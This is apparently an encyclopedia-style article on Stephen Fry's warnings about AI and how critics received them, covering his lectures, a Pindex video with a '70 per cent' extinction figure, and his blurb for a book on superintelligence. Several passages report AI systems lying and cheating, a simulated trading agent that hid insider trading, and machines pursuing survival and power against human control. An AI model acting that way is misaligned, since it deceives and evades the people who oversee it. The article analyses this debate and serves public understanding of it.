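# Stephen Fry's Warnings about AI: Reception and Criticism

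## The 2024 King's College London lecture and the question of expertise

Stephen Fry is a British actor, comedian, writer and broadcaster known for the BBC comedy *Blackadder* and for hosting the quiz show *QI*. He has lectured on artificial intelligence since at least 2017. Since 2023 he has warned that advanced AI could escape human control and has asked governments to regulate it. He has made this case in lectures, a series of online videos and a book endorsement, and by signing a call to prohibit superintelligence. He has never worked as a computer scientist, and some of his critics have focused more on that than on his argument.

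*Superintelligence* here means AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. *Existential risk from AI* means the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Fry talks about fraud, surveillance and the conduct of technology companies at least as often as about either of these, and his lack of training counts against him much more on some of these subjects than on others.

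### Fry's record with technology

In a lecture at the Hay literary festival in Wales, Fry (2017) said that he bought his first computer in 1982 and joined text-only bulletin boards later in that decade, before the World Wide Web existed. He went on to write a technology column for the *Guardian*, "Dork Talk". In its first instalment, according to Open Culture's *Stephen Fry Explains Why Artificial Intelligence Has a "70% Risk of Killing Us All"* (2024), he claimed to have owned the second Macintosh sold in Europe. (The novelist Douglas Adams, he said, had bought the first.)

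Fry's Hay lecture in May 2017 already contained much of what he would say later. He introduced himself as "no computer scientist, coder or programmer". He forecast artificial general intelligence, by which he meant machines that think as humans do, and cited a 2013 survey of experts whose median guess for its arrival was 2040. He thought superintelligence would probably follow. His advice was "Prepare", and he dismissed hopes of holding the technology back, saying "No technology has ever been stopped." Eight years later he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so he seems to have changed his view considerably on that point.

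In September 2017 Fry gave the Shannon Luminary Lecture at Bell Labs, Nokia's American research laboratory. Nokia Bell Labs' *Stephen Fry "The future of humanity and technology"* includes a filmed conversation about AI between Fry and Marcus Weldon, who then ran the laboratory and who also figures in the events of 2024. Boing Boing's *Stephen Fry's lecture on a hopeful, cautious, excited vision of a better technological world* (2017) called the talk "outstanding and inspiring". Siegel, in *summing up 93*, quoted a warning from the talk that has aged well, that advertisers and app developers would soon use the label "AI" for software they had been selling as "proprietary algorithms".

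Fry's tone was darker when he spoke at the CogX technology festival in September 2023, after the arrival of chatbots. In *Stephen Fry on How to use AI as a force for good*, Fry (2023) again began with a disclaimer, telling the audience that they would hear from people "far more qualified than I" on matters "technical, mathematical, financial, and corporate". He then played a clip of his own voice narrating a documentary about the Dutch resistance and said he had never read any of it. Somebody had cloned his voice from his recordings of the seven Harry Potter novels, without his knowledge or permission. He could therefore speak about voice cloning from personal experience.

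He also asked at CogX whether AI could have rules like those people accept for broadcasting and for cars, such as driving tests, speed limits and seat belts. One problem he saw was that American guardrails would not work abroad. He worried most about China, which he expected to build AI around the Communist Party's values. The other problem was a lack of trust, since Britain set up the BBC and the rules of the road when people still deferred to authority, and now, he said, "we trust no one".

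### The argument of the 2024 lecture

Fry spoke at King's on 12 September 2024. King's College London had advertised a free public lecture, the first in a series called Living Well With Technology, with a conversation between Fry and Weldon to follow. Fry afterwards published the text on Substack as *AI: A Means to an End or a Means to Our End?*

Fry's argument rests on the claim that people understand well enough how technology changes but are "decidedly hopeless" at predicting "how it changes us", as Roar News' *He's A National Treasure* quoted him for the university's students. He expected the change to be large and slow. At CogX he had described a tsunami massing behind a family on a beach, but in this lecture he preferred the image of a "creeping tide". He also compared AI to a river that people must channel, dredge and dam. PRINT's *Meanwhile*, a column by the designer Daniel Benneworth-Gray,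 highlighted both the river and Fry's comparison of data to crude oil. In the second comparison, billions of people have dropped scraps of writing, talk and play into the sediment, and technology companies drill for the oil, refine it and sell it back to them.

Fry then asked what machines would leave to humans. *Steven Fry* (Bownds, 2024) reproduces a long passage in which he uses the First World War as an example. An AI may hold more facts about the war than all historians together, but Fry claimed to know what the war meant because he has read Wilfred Owen's poems. He then qualified this claim. Psychopaths feign empathy convincingly, and he expected machines to do so "very soon". He was also unsure that human speech is so different from a language model's, since children learn the difference between *saunter* and *swagger* from context, as the model does, without being taught it.

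In the part of the lecture that deals with existential risk, Fry turned to natural selection, which he thought people could already see at work in machines. He argued that anything that threatens a system's survival becomes an obstacle for that system to remove. In a passage quoted in *Stephen Fry on AI's Ability to Manipulate and Mislead* (RethinkingLife, 2025), a post on the parenting forum Mumsnet, he listed things that AI systems had already done, including altering and relaunching their own code, lying and cheating. He supported the list with an article from the journal *Patterns*, which warns of harms ranging from fraud and election tampering to "losing control of AI systems".

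In the extract that TidBITS's *AI* reproduced, Fry granted that machines can go wrong on their own, but he named "a greater and more urgent problem", their misuse by "the three Cs": countries, corporations and criminals. He said that greed unites them, and repeated the word until it became a joke. According to Roar News, he called Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg "the worst polluters in human history". This was a change from a year earlier, when he told the CogX audience that it "must mean something" that both men had joined a meeting in Washington that reported a consensus for regulating AI.

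Fry borrowed his remedy from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had been warning about "counterfeit people" since at least June 2023, the date of Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast on the subject, *Prof. Daniel Dennett* (2023). The proposal has two parts. The first is that AI will disrupt society about as much as money did, so states should regulate it as strictly and, in Fry's word, as "multilaterally" as they regulate money. The second is that the law should treat an AI system that passes for a human being as a forgery. States have punished people who forge currency for centuries because forgery destroys the trust that makes a currency work, and such a system does the same damage to trust between people.

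The comparison with money suits Fry's purpose better than his 2023 comparisons with cars and broadcasters. His problem with those earlier models was that they stopped at national borders, and governments already cooperate across borders to police money. The comparison is weaker on identifying forgeries, because a central bank knows which notes it printed, while nobody issues people and a forged person made of text has no serial number. Enforcement would therefore depend on marking or detecting machine output, and whether that can work is an engineering question. TidBITS raised a different doubt in passing, that governments have already had trouble with cryptocurrency.

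Fry ended with an appeal for pressure on corporations "from all sides", including universities, courts, unions, students and pensioners. Corporations care more about what AI can do than about its safety, he said, and only such pressure would change that. King's College London's *AI development should not be left to tech companies* (2024) reports that the best he could offer on how to persuade leaders to put greed aside was a line from Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto on nuclear weapons: "remember your humanity and forget the rest". This was an odd ending, since Fry had just recommended comparing AI to money rather than to the bomb. On the TidBITS forum, one reader objected to the nuclear comparison because everyone can picture what a nuclear weapon does, nobody keeps one at home for everyday uses, and companies do not own them but are the main force behind AI. Another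 replied that people in the early atomic years had also promised peaceful uses for nuclear explosives, in mining and propulsion.

Four months later, Fry said much the same to teachers and education companies at the Bett show in London. LBC's *Sir Stephen Fry says AI is 'not immune from contamination'* (2025) reports that he again used the three Cs and the water image, this time with raw sewage in the water, and again demanded that AI should "declare itself". He added that AI could be of "unbelievable use" in schools if it questioned children the way Socrates questioned his pupils.

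### The praise, and who gave it

The warmest official response came from the hosts. In a statement for the university's report, Marion Thain, who directs the Digital Futures Institute, praised the lecture series and its mix of disciplines but did not mention Fry. Weldon praised Fry for having "eloquently" shown that people must first define what it means to be human. Weldon is a respected technologist, but he was not an independent judge, because he chairs the institute's advisory council, shared the stage with Fry that evening and had interviewed him at Bell Labs seven years before.

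He did do more than applaud. In an essay for the institute, Weldon, in *Reflections*, worked through the lecture together with *Nexus*, a book by the historian Yuval Noah Harari that came out in the same week. Weldon argued that a machine need not possess every human kind of intelligence to cause trouble. It only has to imitate them well enough that nobody can tell the difference. People would then face systems that they could neither recognise nor understand. His answer was transparency, in five requirements:

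- **Identification.** An AI system must identify itself as one when a person asks.
- **Validity.** It must disclose its goals, where its training data came from, and how its answers fare against tests with known results.
- **Influence.** A system that recommends content, or moderates or joins a community, must reveal its presence and the principle on which it selects material.
- **Benevolence.** It must guarantee not to use a person's data to that person's material detriment. A diagnosis it has inferred, for instance, must stay within the context that produced it.
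- **Explanation.** It must give the essential logic of an answer in plain narrative, with the main factors and what would have changed the result.

The first of these is close to Dennett's rule against forgery, as Weldon himself notes. The last is hard to reconcile with his description of such systems' reasoning as "inherently impenetrable", because it requires them to explain that reasoning in words that people can follow. If he is right that the reasoning is impenetrable, the explanation may be plausible without reliably reflecting what the system did, and Weldon does not say how anyone would check.

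Readers with no stake in the event also praised the lecture as a piece of writing, but they did little to test whether Fry was right. TidBITS, a long-running news site for Apple users, called the text "compellingly written and darkly humorous". Deric Bownds, a retired biology professor who writes MindBlog, called it "brilliant". Benneworth-Gray thought it "incredible, terrifying, thought-provoking", though he caught Fry confusing Dartford with Dartmouth. In Scoop, a New Zealand news site, the columnist Martin LeFevre quoted the lecture at length and mostly with approval. He objected to Fry's line that humans live and die "like any other life form", which he considered careless about a species that is wrecking the planet's climate.

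A commenter in the TidBITS forum claimed to have spent a couple of decades in aerospace, working on neural networks and autonomous control. The commenter worried about the quality of the data that language models learn from, but thought machines were unlikely to turn on humanity, since true autonomy would need hardware that engineers had barely begun to build. The commenter still found the lecture's main concern sound, writing that Fry was "talking about the human side", which the commenter considered harder than the technical side. The forum gives no way to check the commenter's credentials, so the comment has to be judged on its reasoning, which is strong.

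### Does it matter that Fry is not an expert?

A contributor to SoylentNews, a volunteer-run discussion site for technology news, thought Fry's record of "outstandingly wrong predictions" should count against him, citing his earlier belief that social media would bring universal friendship. Fry often tells this story against himself. At Hay he recalled believing that the internet would dissolve borders and end tribalism, and invited the audience to laugh. At CogX he called such hopes "criminally naive", and at King's he called himself "the chump who thought social media could save the world".

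Fry uses himself as an example of how people can foresee devices but not their consequences. He argues that governments should therefore write rules for AI without waiting for a reliable forecast of what it will do. Critics who reply that Fry is a bad forecaster are agreeing with his premise that people cannot foresee these consequences.

Fry's misjudgment of the internet is also a reason to be uncertain about his warnings on AI. He was too hopeful then and may be too fearful now, partly because the first mistake still stings. He raised this possibility himself at Hay, where he asked aloud whether he had merely swung from idiotic optimism to despair. He is also rather generous to himself when he says, as he did at CogX, that everyone else interested in the field is an equally hopeless prophet. At least one person did foresee trouble, since Fry's own Hay lecture quotes the Canadian media theorist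 Marshall McLuhan predicting in 1962 that electronic media would bring on "panic terrors" and a return to tribal life.

Fry's other forecasts have been mixed. He was right about the AI label, but in the Hay lecture he also said that the world had "passed Peak Trump", and Donald Trump won a second term in 2024. Predictions about AI based only on Fry's sense of where things are heading therefore deserve little weight.

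Older and more awkward evidence about Fry's technical knowledge comes from Orlowski (2013), *Furious Stephen Fry blasts 'evil' Reg*, which examined explanations he had given on an extended edition of *QI*. Fry had said that a satellite navigation device sends a signal up to several satellites, which work out its position from the delays. In fact the device only receives timing signals from the satellites and calculates its position itself. He had also said, wrongly, that email depends on exactly synchronised atomic clocks. Orlowski, a technology journalist at The Register, wrote with relish and was a party to the quarrel; Fry had called the site "evil" but, by Orlowski's account, had not disputed the facts. The article also predates the first of the AI lectures discussed here by four years. Still, these are the mistakes of a fluent speaker who knows the technical vocabulary but not how the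 technology works, and he has made smaller ones since. At CogX he dated Garry Kasparov's defeat by the chess computer Deep Blue to 1996. Kasparov lost a game that year but won the match, and lost the rematch in 1997.

Fry's lack of technical expertise matters more for some claims in the King's lecture than for others. Whether AI systems already deceive people or rewrite their own code is a technical question, but Fry cited research in *Patterns*, so the claim depends on that research and not on his authority. It is in some tension with what he had said a year earlier, when he borrowed the linguist Emily Bender's phrase and called chatbots "stochastic parrots", with no intelligence in any meaningful sense. The two views are compatible, since a system's output can mislead people whether or not there is a mind behind it, and his comparison with psychopaths suggests that he had something like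 this in view. But it takes expertise to explain how such a system would acquire an interest in its own survival, and Fry's only explanation is natural selection.

The charge that companies put capability before safety concerns budgets, incentives and conduct, on which a machine-learning engineer has no special authority. Neither does Fry. His CogX disclaimer covered "financial, and corporate" questions as well as technical ones, so his defenders cannot simply present him as an authority on how companies behave. He does have a long acquaintance with the industry, the experience of having his voice stolen, and an argument that anyone can check against what the companies do. He made a similar point at CogX, where he told the audience that obvious things sometimes need the most repetition.

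Fry's proposals for regulation raise both political and technical questions. Citizens and legislators should decide whether passing off a machine as a person is a crime, but Fry needs people like Weldon to explain whether the engineering would allow anyone to enforce such a law.

Apart from Weldon, no named technologist seems to have responded publicly to the lecture. The objection that Fry lacks expertise has therefore come mostly from people whose own expertise is unknown. An anonymous user on the Mumsnet thread called Fry a clown and asked why anyone should trust him on AI, but the user objected mainly to his views on women's rights and did not rebut his argument about AI.

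The objection is strongest against the warning about loss of control, which depends entirely on how AI systems behave and how they will develop. That warning was a secondary theme at King's, and a listener could reject it, as the aerospace engineer more or less did, and still accept the rest of the lecture. It is central to the videos, the book endorsement and the call for a prohibition.

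## The "70 per cent" video and the charge of alarmism

In the summer of 2024 Fry narrated a video about a "$100 billion plan" that, according to the video's title, had a 70 per cent risk of killing us all. Because this warning about loss of control includes a number, viewers can ask where the number came from and whether the evidence supports it. Sceptics raise much the same questions when they accuse AI campaigners of *alarmism*, or overstating the danger relative to the evidence.

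### Fry's part in the videos

Pindex, the company behind the video, began as a website for schools. Marshall (2016), in *Stephen Fry Launches Pindex, a "Pinterest for Education"*, described it as a self-funded platform of educational videos and infographics, run by a team of four that included Fry. He gave "creative direction" and had already voiced a film about the Large Hadron Collider, and more were planned on subjects including robots and drones. Tech Monitor reported that his co-founders were a teacher and a parent who both thought schools lacked engaging materials.

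It is unclear who wrote the scripts for the AI videos, which include another from February 2025 on new evidence of extinction risk. Fry's role at Pindex goes beyond narration, but he may be reading someone else's words, so the videos are weaker evidence of his opinions than the lectures he gave under his own name.

He also had help from campaigners. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, told its newsletter readers that it had helped Pindex to produce "a popular new video" with Fry. It gave the subject as the risks of developing, and investing in, ever more powerful AI, which fits the $100 billion video. If that is the one, viewers should know that the physicist Max Tegmark, who speaks in it as an expert, co-founded the institute. (Other AI-safety groups have since approached popular video makers, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.)

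Fry's name also appears on Digital Engine, a YouTube channel that seems to have the same makers. In November 2025 it thanked him under one of its videos and asked viewers for donations through Pindex's Patreon page. LunarCrush, a social media tracker, lists a Digital Engine video from August 2024 called "Stephen Fry shows why Elon Musk's robots may kill us all". It looks like a shorter version of a film from nine days earlier, because both have the same list of sources. The longer film's title now mentions a "$500b AI project" and a plan of Donald Trump's. Trump announced a project of that size in January 2025, so somebody seems to have changed the title months after the upload to suit the news.

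The titles are advertising. The channel depends on sponsors and donations, so it has good reason to want clicks. It is harder to say how many people watched the 70 per cent video. LunarCrush counts "engagements" rather than views, and recorded 24,900 of them for the short August film.

### What Fry argues in the video

Behind the title is a fairly standard version of the case that AI-safety researchers have made for years. In Open Culture's summary, it starts from the subgoals "to survive, deceive, and gain power". A system with almost any goal has a reason to adopt these, since it cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off, and more power usually helps. Engineers cannot simply look for such subgoals, because they lie "hidden among billions of parameters", the numbers that training adjusts inside a model. Fry's example is a stock-trading AI that engaged in insider trading and then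 lied about it. (The trading took place in a simulated test.)

At King's, Fry's only explanation of why a machine would care about its own survival was natural selection. The video includes a version of this from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects that when AIs compete, those with more sense of self-preservation will win. Hinton's colleague Stuart Russell gives a better explanation in the video, saying that people should worry about machines "not because they're conscious, but because they're competent". Even without any fear of death, a competent machine may act pre-emptively against anything that could stop it from achieving the objective that people gave it.

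The script is also less fatalistic than the title. Fry presents the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that halting AI development could be a mistake, because a disaster that AI might have prevented could kill everyone instead. He complains that nearly all the research money goes into making AI more capable rather than safer. He concludes that people can still "point it in the right direction".

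### Where the 70 per cent came from

An obvious candidate is Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to chart the progress of AI and left in April 2024 because he had lost hope that the company would act responsibly. That June the *New York Post* (2024), following the *New York Times*, reported that he estimated a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI will "destroy or severely harm humanity". Digital Engine has since praised his record as a forecaster.

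Viewers who examined the video closely found that its on-screen text instead credited a 70 per cent chance of extinction to two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. According to Fry's script, a newer model released during production gave a lower figure, 40 to 50 per cent. When the video's makers told it to be completely honest and blunt, it gave humanity a 30 to 40 per cent chance of survival, which means a 60 to 70 per cent chance of extinction.

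The chatbot's estimate rose by twenty points when the questioner asked for bluntness, which makes it unreliable. In at least one exchange the makers had also asked a chatbot to make its answer more entertaining. Digital Engine told viewers in 2022 that "We never change the AI's words", and there is no reason to doubt it, but the wording of a question can still change the answer. A language model composes its reply from patterns in what people have written, so its 70 per cent at best reflects some human debate. Kokotajlo's figure may still have influenced the title, and he can at least be asked to defend that figure.

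The title would be wrong even as a report of Kokotajlo's view, because his estimate included severe harm short of extinction and concerned advanced AI in general. The title attaches the risk to one plan, apparently the "leaked $100b OpenAI plan" that Digital Engine had mentioned in April 2024. Open Culture then ran a headline in which Fry explains why artificial intelligence as a whole has a "70% Risk of Killing Us All", and did not address the number's source in its article. Fry thus appeared to endorse an estimate that probably came from a chatbot.

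### What such a number means

AI researchers call a figure like Kokotajlo's a *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". It is a personal probability, a measure of how strongly one person expects a catastrophe. An insurer can calculate the risk of a house fire from the records of many houses, but nobody has records of earlier civilisations that built superintelligence. If no catastrophe comes, that alone will not prove a 70 per cent estimate wrong, because the estimate left a 30 per cent chance of that outcome.

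Such figures are also easy to misread because they may rest on different conditions. If a researcher sees a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years, and a 20 per cent chance that it kills everyone if built, the researcher's p(doom) for the decade from this cause is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent. The same person could honestly tell one interviewer 10 per cent and another 20. Readers therefore learn rather little from a figure without its event, time limit and conditions. The title of Fry's video gave only the event, and gave the wrong one if the figure was Kokotajlo's.

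The table sets his estimate beside more recent ones and some well-known older ones. Most come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| Who | When | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI alignment researcher | November 2026 | "high risk" | AI takeover within three years | Forbes Australia |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | human extinction within a decade | Axios |
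| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | before September 2026 | 10–20% | human extinction caused by AI | Axios |
| Elon Musk | before September 2026 | up to 20% | the same | Axios |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2024 | 70% | humanity destroyed or severely harmed | New York Post |

Seventy per cent is well above the other figures, though Christiano, who gave no number, may not be far from it. Two months before his November warning, he wrote that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they built it before alignment methods had become more robust. A bare percentage would leave out that condition, which is the part of the forecast that people can do something about.

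Survey figures should be read with the same care. Fortune (2023) reported that 36 per cent of AI and computer science researchers in one survey said that entrusting advanced AI with important decisions could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe". That figure is the share of researchers who thought such a disaster possible, not an estimate of its probability.

The people in the table make it hard to dismiss the video's subject as Fry's invention, though they have not shown that AI will probably kill everyone, and several of them work for or run companies that build it. Axios pointed out that inside a laboratory a 10 per cent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas hardly anyone would board an aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The video's title could honestly have said 10 per cent and still been frightening.

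### How viewers received it, and whether the voice was real

The reception was mostly informal. Open Culture summarized the argument sympathetically without testing it. On a forum where people discuss AI risk, one reader called the video the best introduction for a layperson they had seen. Another was surprised by how little of it was plainly false, and objected only to a suggestion that OpenAI had broken a promise not to work with armed forces, because they thought the company had merely changed its terms of service.

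The most critical reader there accepted that AI could be dangerous and had written an introduction to the subject. This reader objected to the chatbots' estimates, to footage chosen to frighten, and to the claim that Anthropic had found AI deception to be undetectable. Later work showed that simple tests of a model's internal activity could detect that kind of deception. The reader's broader complaint was that the makers used methods of persuasion that would work just as well for a false conclusion. The reader admitted that their own more careful text had not gone viral.

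Some readers on the forum wondered whether the voice was really Fry's. One was suspicious because so many of the channel's titles included his name. Others replied that he had co-founded the company and that some of its videos with him were up to seven years old, from a time when synthetic voices were not good enough to fool anyone. Somebody pointed out that the older videos do not rule out a fake voice in the new one. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter is better evidence, if it refers to the same film, because the institute helped make the film and named Fry as the actor in it.

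The doubt was still reasonable, because Fry had said at CogX in 2023 that somebody had already cloned his voice. A year later, people who wanted to believe his warning had to use the age of old videos to work out whether he had given it. He later addressed this problem at King's with his proposal about forgery.

### The sceptics' case

The two fullest statements of the alarmism charge come from British commentators who do not mention Fry. Norman Lewis published *The problem with AI apocalypticism* in the online magazine Spiked in 2023, days after the heads of several AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction. He thought the signatories overestimated the technology and underestimated people. He argued that society decides which inventions to adopt and how to adapt them, so it is a mistake to treat humans as passive in the face of whatever machines become. He also asked why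 a superhuman intelligence would want to destroy anyone.

Russell's remark in the video directly answers that last question, since a machine can do harm while pursuing an ordinary objective, without wanting to. Lewis's claim that ChatGPT "can only regurgitate language" is now out of date, after what Axios called "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy and hacking ability. His point about human agency is sounder, but it does not count against Fry. People who believe that society can steer technology ought to be open to regulation, one of the main ways societies do so, yet Lewis regards the rush to regulate as a symptom of fatalism.

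Toby Young, a Conservative peer, repeated the charge in May 2026 in The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria*. He criticised Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer at Google X, and *Chasing Utopia*, a documentary about Gawdat's warnings. Young doubted that artificial general intelligence was near. He suspected that tech founders and academics preach doom to become public intellectuals, and that educated liberals like to hear it because the remedy is more jobs for people like them. He compared the film's imagery to "a cheesy horror film" and recalled Al Gore's forecast that the Arctic would lose its summer ice by 2014.

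The New World's *AI isn't a threat, says noted science expert Toby Young* replied with sarcasm, mostly about Young's career and A-level results. It is fair to point out that Young has no more scientific training than the celebrities whom columns like his mock. But a rule that only experts may speak would silence Fry too. The reply also misreported Young as calling AI "absolutely nothing to worry about". He thought that coders, lawyers and accountants should worry, and that using AI in policing and security threatened civil rights.

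An analysis from Brookings, an American think tank, contains a more moderate version of the charge. According to the analysis, AI companies were "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity, contrary to the industry consensus, but laboratories must eventually deal with the risk if they want to build superintelligence. This disagreement is about timing, so Fry's complaint about how little money goes into safety would still apply even if the analysis were right.

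Young's remark about horror films fits the video, and a reader with no sympathy for his politics made the same objection to the footage. His suspicion about motives fits the channel, which depends on attention, better than it fits Fry, who was famous long before he talked about AI. His main argument against regulation is that companies will look after safety themselves because a rogue chatbot would destroy their business. Hubinger's statement in September 2026 counts against this argument. According to Axios, he said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, and the company was then weeks away from selling shares to the public.

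The charge is weakest against what Fry says in his own name. At King's he called misuse by people the more urgent problem, and in the text that TidBITS quoted he continued, "We are the danger." Young, who was worried about civil rights, might have agreed with much of that lecture. But Fry can't entirely disown the title, because he co-founded the company, lent it his voice and, at least when it started, directed its creative work.

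At CogX, Fry defended repeating the obvious by pointing to artists such as Goya and Francis Bacon, who have often reminded people that they are going to die. The comparison makes the video look better than it should, because everyone knows that death is certain, and nobody knows that extinction by AI is. An artist can remind people of death without citing a source, but Pindex needed one for its 70 per cent figure and should have said in the title whose figure it was.

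## The endorsement of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence for general readers. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and Soares is its president. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone. They say developers cannot choose the goals of the systems they train, and they expect a superintelligence to seek power whatever its goal, much as Fry had argued in his video. They call for an immediate worldwide halt.

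Fry endorsed the book in a blurb, backing a starker claim than he had made at King's a year earlier. There he had worried more about people misusing AI, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think it makes no difference who builds the machine.

### What Fry could judge

Fry's full endorsement is on the British publisher Penguin's page for the paperback of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He calls it the most important book he has read for years and wants to stand over every political and corporate leader until they have read it. He praises the authors' "brilliant gift for analogy, metaphor and parable". He says the book explains AI engineering, cognition and neuroscience to the general reader better than any other on the subject, and that he has "waded through scores of them". He ends by urging everyone to "wake the fuck up".

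Fry is a good judge of how clear the book is to general readers. He is the kind of reader it is meant for, he has written for general audiences for decades, and he has plenty of other books to compare it with. If he says the parables helped him follow the argument, there is no reason to doubt him. But he cannot certify that the book's engineering claims are right, because a lay reader may find a mistaken explanation just as clear as a correct one. His forecast that humanity is sleepwalking into disaster depends on those claims.

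Reviewers disagreed with Fry even about the quality of the writing, which is a matter of taste. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) compared the parables to "a school play about road safety" and complained of six pages about alien birds that keep stones in their nests, a story meant to explain how an AI's values might differ from human ones. Transformer's *Book Review*, from a publication that takes the danger seriously, was kinder about the analogies and praised the one about artificial sweeteners: nobody designing natural selection would have expected it to produce a species that invents food without calories, and training may likewise produce preferences that nobody intended. The same reviewer found the prose smug and a chore to read.

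Fry's blurb does not mention the book's remedies, so it does not show that he supports all of them. According to Transformer, they include international monitoring of any cluster larger than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, a ban on publishing research into more efficient AI, and treaties backed by the threat of bombing data centres.

### How the publisher and MIRI used his name

Fry's endorsement is the only one on Penguin's page for the paperback. On Penguin's author page for Nate Soares, it comes first, ahead of Max Tegmark's. Elsewhere Penguin placed it second, after Tegmark's, and shortened it to begin "Better than any book on the subject I've ever read". Fry had written that the book *clarifies* its subject better than any other, which he was competent to judge, but the cut made this a judgement about the whole book.

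MIRI gave him much less space. *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post MIRI published in the months before the book came out, quoted scientists such as the geneticist George Church, as well as the economist and former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and four former security officials. Fry appeared in a footnote with the actors Mark Ruffalo and Patton Oswalt and the musician Grimes. On the campaign's website, *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists him first under "Other Endorsements", below the science and security groups, with asterisks in place of the swear word that Penguin printed.

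Penguin and MIRI probably had different readers in mind. Penguin was selling the book in a country where nearly everyone knows Fry, while MIRI wanted to persuade Washington. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) said he had asked a friend who worked on AI legislation which endorsements would most impress people there. By the book's first anniversary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) used other names to illustrate the range of the book's admirers: Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

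### The argument about filtered evidence

MIRI's post described the book's reception as "remarkably strong", and readers on an AI risk forum began to argue about what the endorsements proved. The argument was about endorsements in general, and commenters who named particular endorsers rarely mentioned Fry and mostly discussed Bernanke, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the retired general Jack Shanahan.

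One commenter objected that MIRI had used its connections to send the book to famous people and had then published praise from those who liked it. The commenter thought that this list had no value as evidence unless the book had also gone to sceptics. Evidence is *filtered* in this way when someone shows the favourable items and leaves out the rest. Yudkowsky himself had explained the problem years before in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, where he imagined a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things, for example that the box has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds more often have one, but can leave out any evidence that the box is empty.

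Somebody replied that people use filtered evidence all the time. Job applicants choose referees who will speak well of them, and employers still learn something by calling. The objector rejected the comparison because an applicant has to choose from a short list of people who know them from work, while a publicist can approach any number of famous people, most of whom cannot tell whether a book about AI is correct. The objector did concede that "no value" had been too strong, since a book that nobody would praise would look worse than one with a few admirers. But they still thought the evidence very weak, and pointed out that sensible readers normally ignore blurbs.

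This criticism seems right, and defenders of the list did not really contest it. One of them agreed that the endorsements were "extremely little" evidence that the book was correct, but thought they showed a change in the *Overton window*, the range of opinions that respectable people feel able to express in public. People in AI safety had sought endorsements like these for many projects over the years, and failed. Others argued that the book's title makes strangers wonder whether its authors are cranks, and that a recommendation from a former head of the Federal Reserve gives them a reason to open it.

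The endorsements may not even show that the Overton window had shifted. The person who got the book to Bernanke, through a childhood friend whose father is an economist, guessed that it would have received roughly the same blurbs in 2021, and maybe in 2016. If so, MIRI got the endorsements because it had written a more persuasive book and asked more people, and opinion may have changed little.

Fry's endorsement is weak evidence of such a change in any case, because his fears about AI were already well known and he risked little by praising the book. Shanahan's endorsement was more informative, because he wrote that he was sceptical that AI development was heading towards extinction but still recommended serious consideration of the book's proposals.

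### How the authors chose whom to ask

A member of MIRI's team answered the objection by saying that, apart from some obvious allies, they had mostly considered whether a person's endorsement would help, and much less whether the person would like the book. They had expected Church, Schneier, Bernanke and Shanahan to disagree with it. They had not sent out very many copies and had received few negative reactions, though some of the people who never replied may have read the book and disliked it.

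Soares said cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies. Of about seven national security professionals the team approached, five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave his qualified statement and one had no time. Soares put Fry, Bernanke and Church in another group of people the team had reached through "very tangential" connections. Most of that group gave solid endorsements, but he could not say how many people were in it because the team's table of its attempts "quickly devolved into chaos".

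This answers part of the objection, because MIRI did not collect praise only from its friends, and a high acceptance rate among near-strangers is stronger evidence than a handful of endorsements from hundreds of letters. Soares also mentioned briefly that most people who work in AI declined to comment. They may have been worried about their employers, but they were the people best able to judge whether the book's engineering claims were right.

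### A worked example

It matters how many people a campaign approaches, as an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose each celebrity independently endorses a sound book with probability 10 per cent and an unsound one with probability 5 per cent. A reader who picks one celebrity in advance, and then learns that this person endorsed the book, should double the odds that it is sound. This would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 67 per cent.

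Suppose the campaign approaches 50 celebrities and the reader learns only that at least one said yes. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent, for a sound book and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3 per cent, for an unsound one. The campaign will nearly always have somebody to quote, so a reader who thought the book 50 per cent likely to be sound should raise that only to about 52 per cent. Printing the celebrity's name adds no evidence if the campaign chose the name after seeing who had agreed.

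A reader who knows both the number of endorsements and the number of people approached can do better, as the last three rows show.

| What the reader learns | Chance if the book is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Odds that it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, picked in advance, endorses it | 10% | 5% | multiply by 2 |
| At least one of 50 endorses it | 99.5% | 92.3% | multiply by 1.08 |
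| Exactly five of 10 endorse it | 0.15% | 0.006% | multiply by 24 |
| Exactly five of 50 endorse it | 18.5% | 6.6% | multiply by 2.8 |
| Exactly five of 100 endorse it | 3.4% | 18.0% | divide by 5 |

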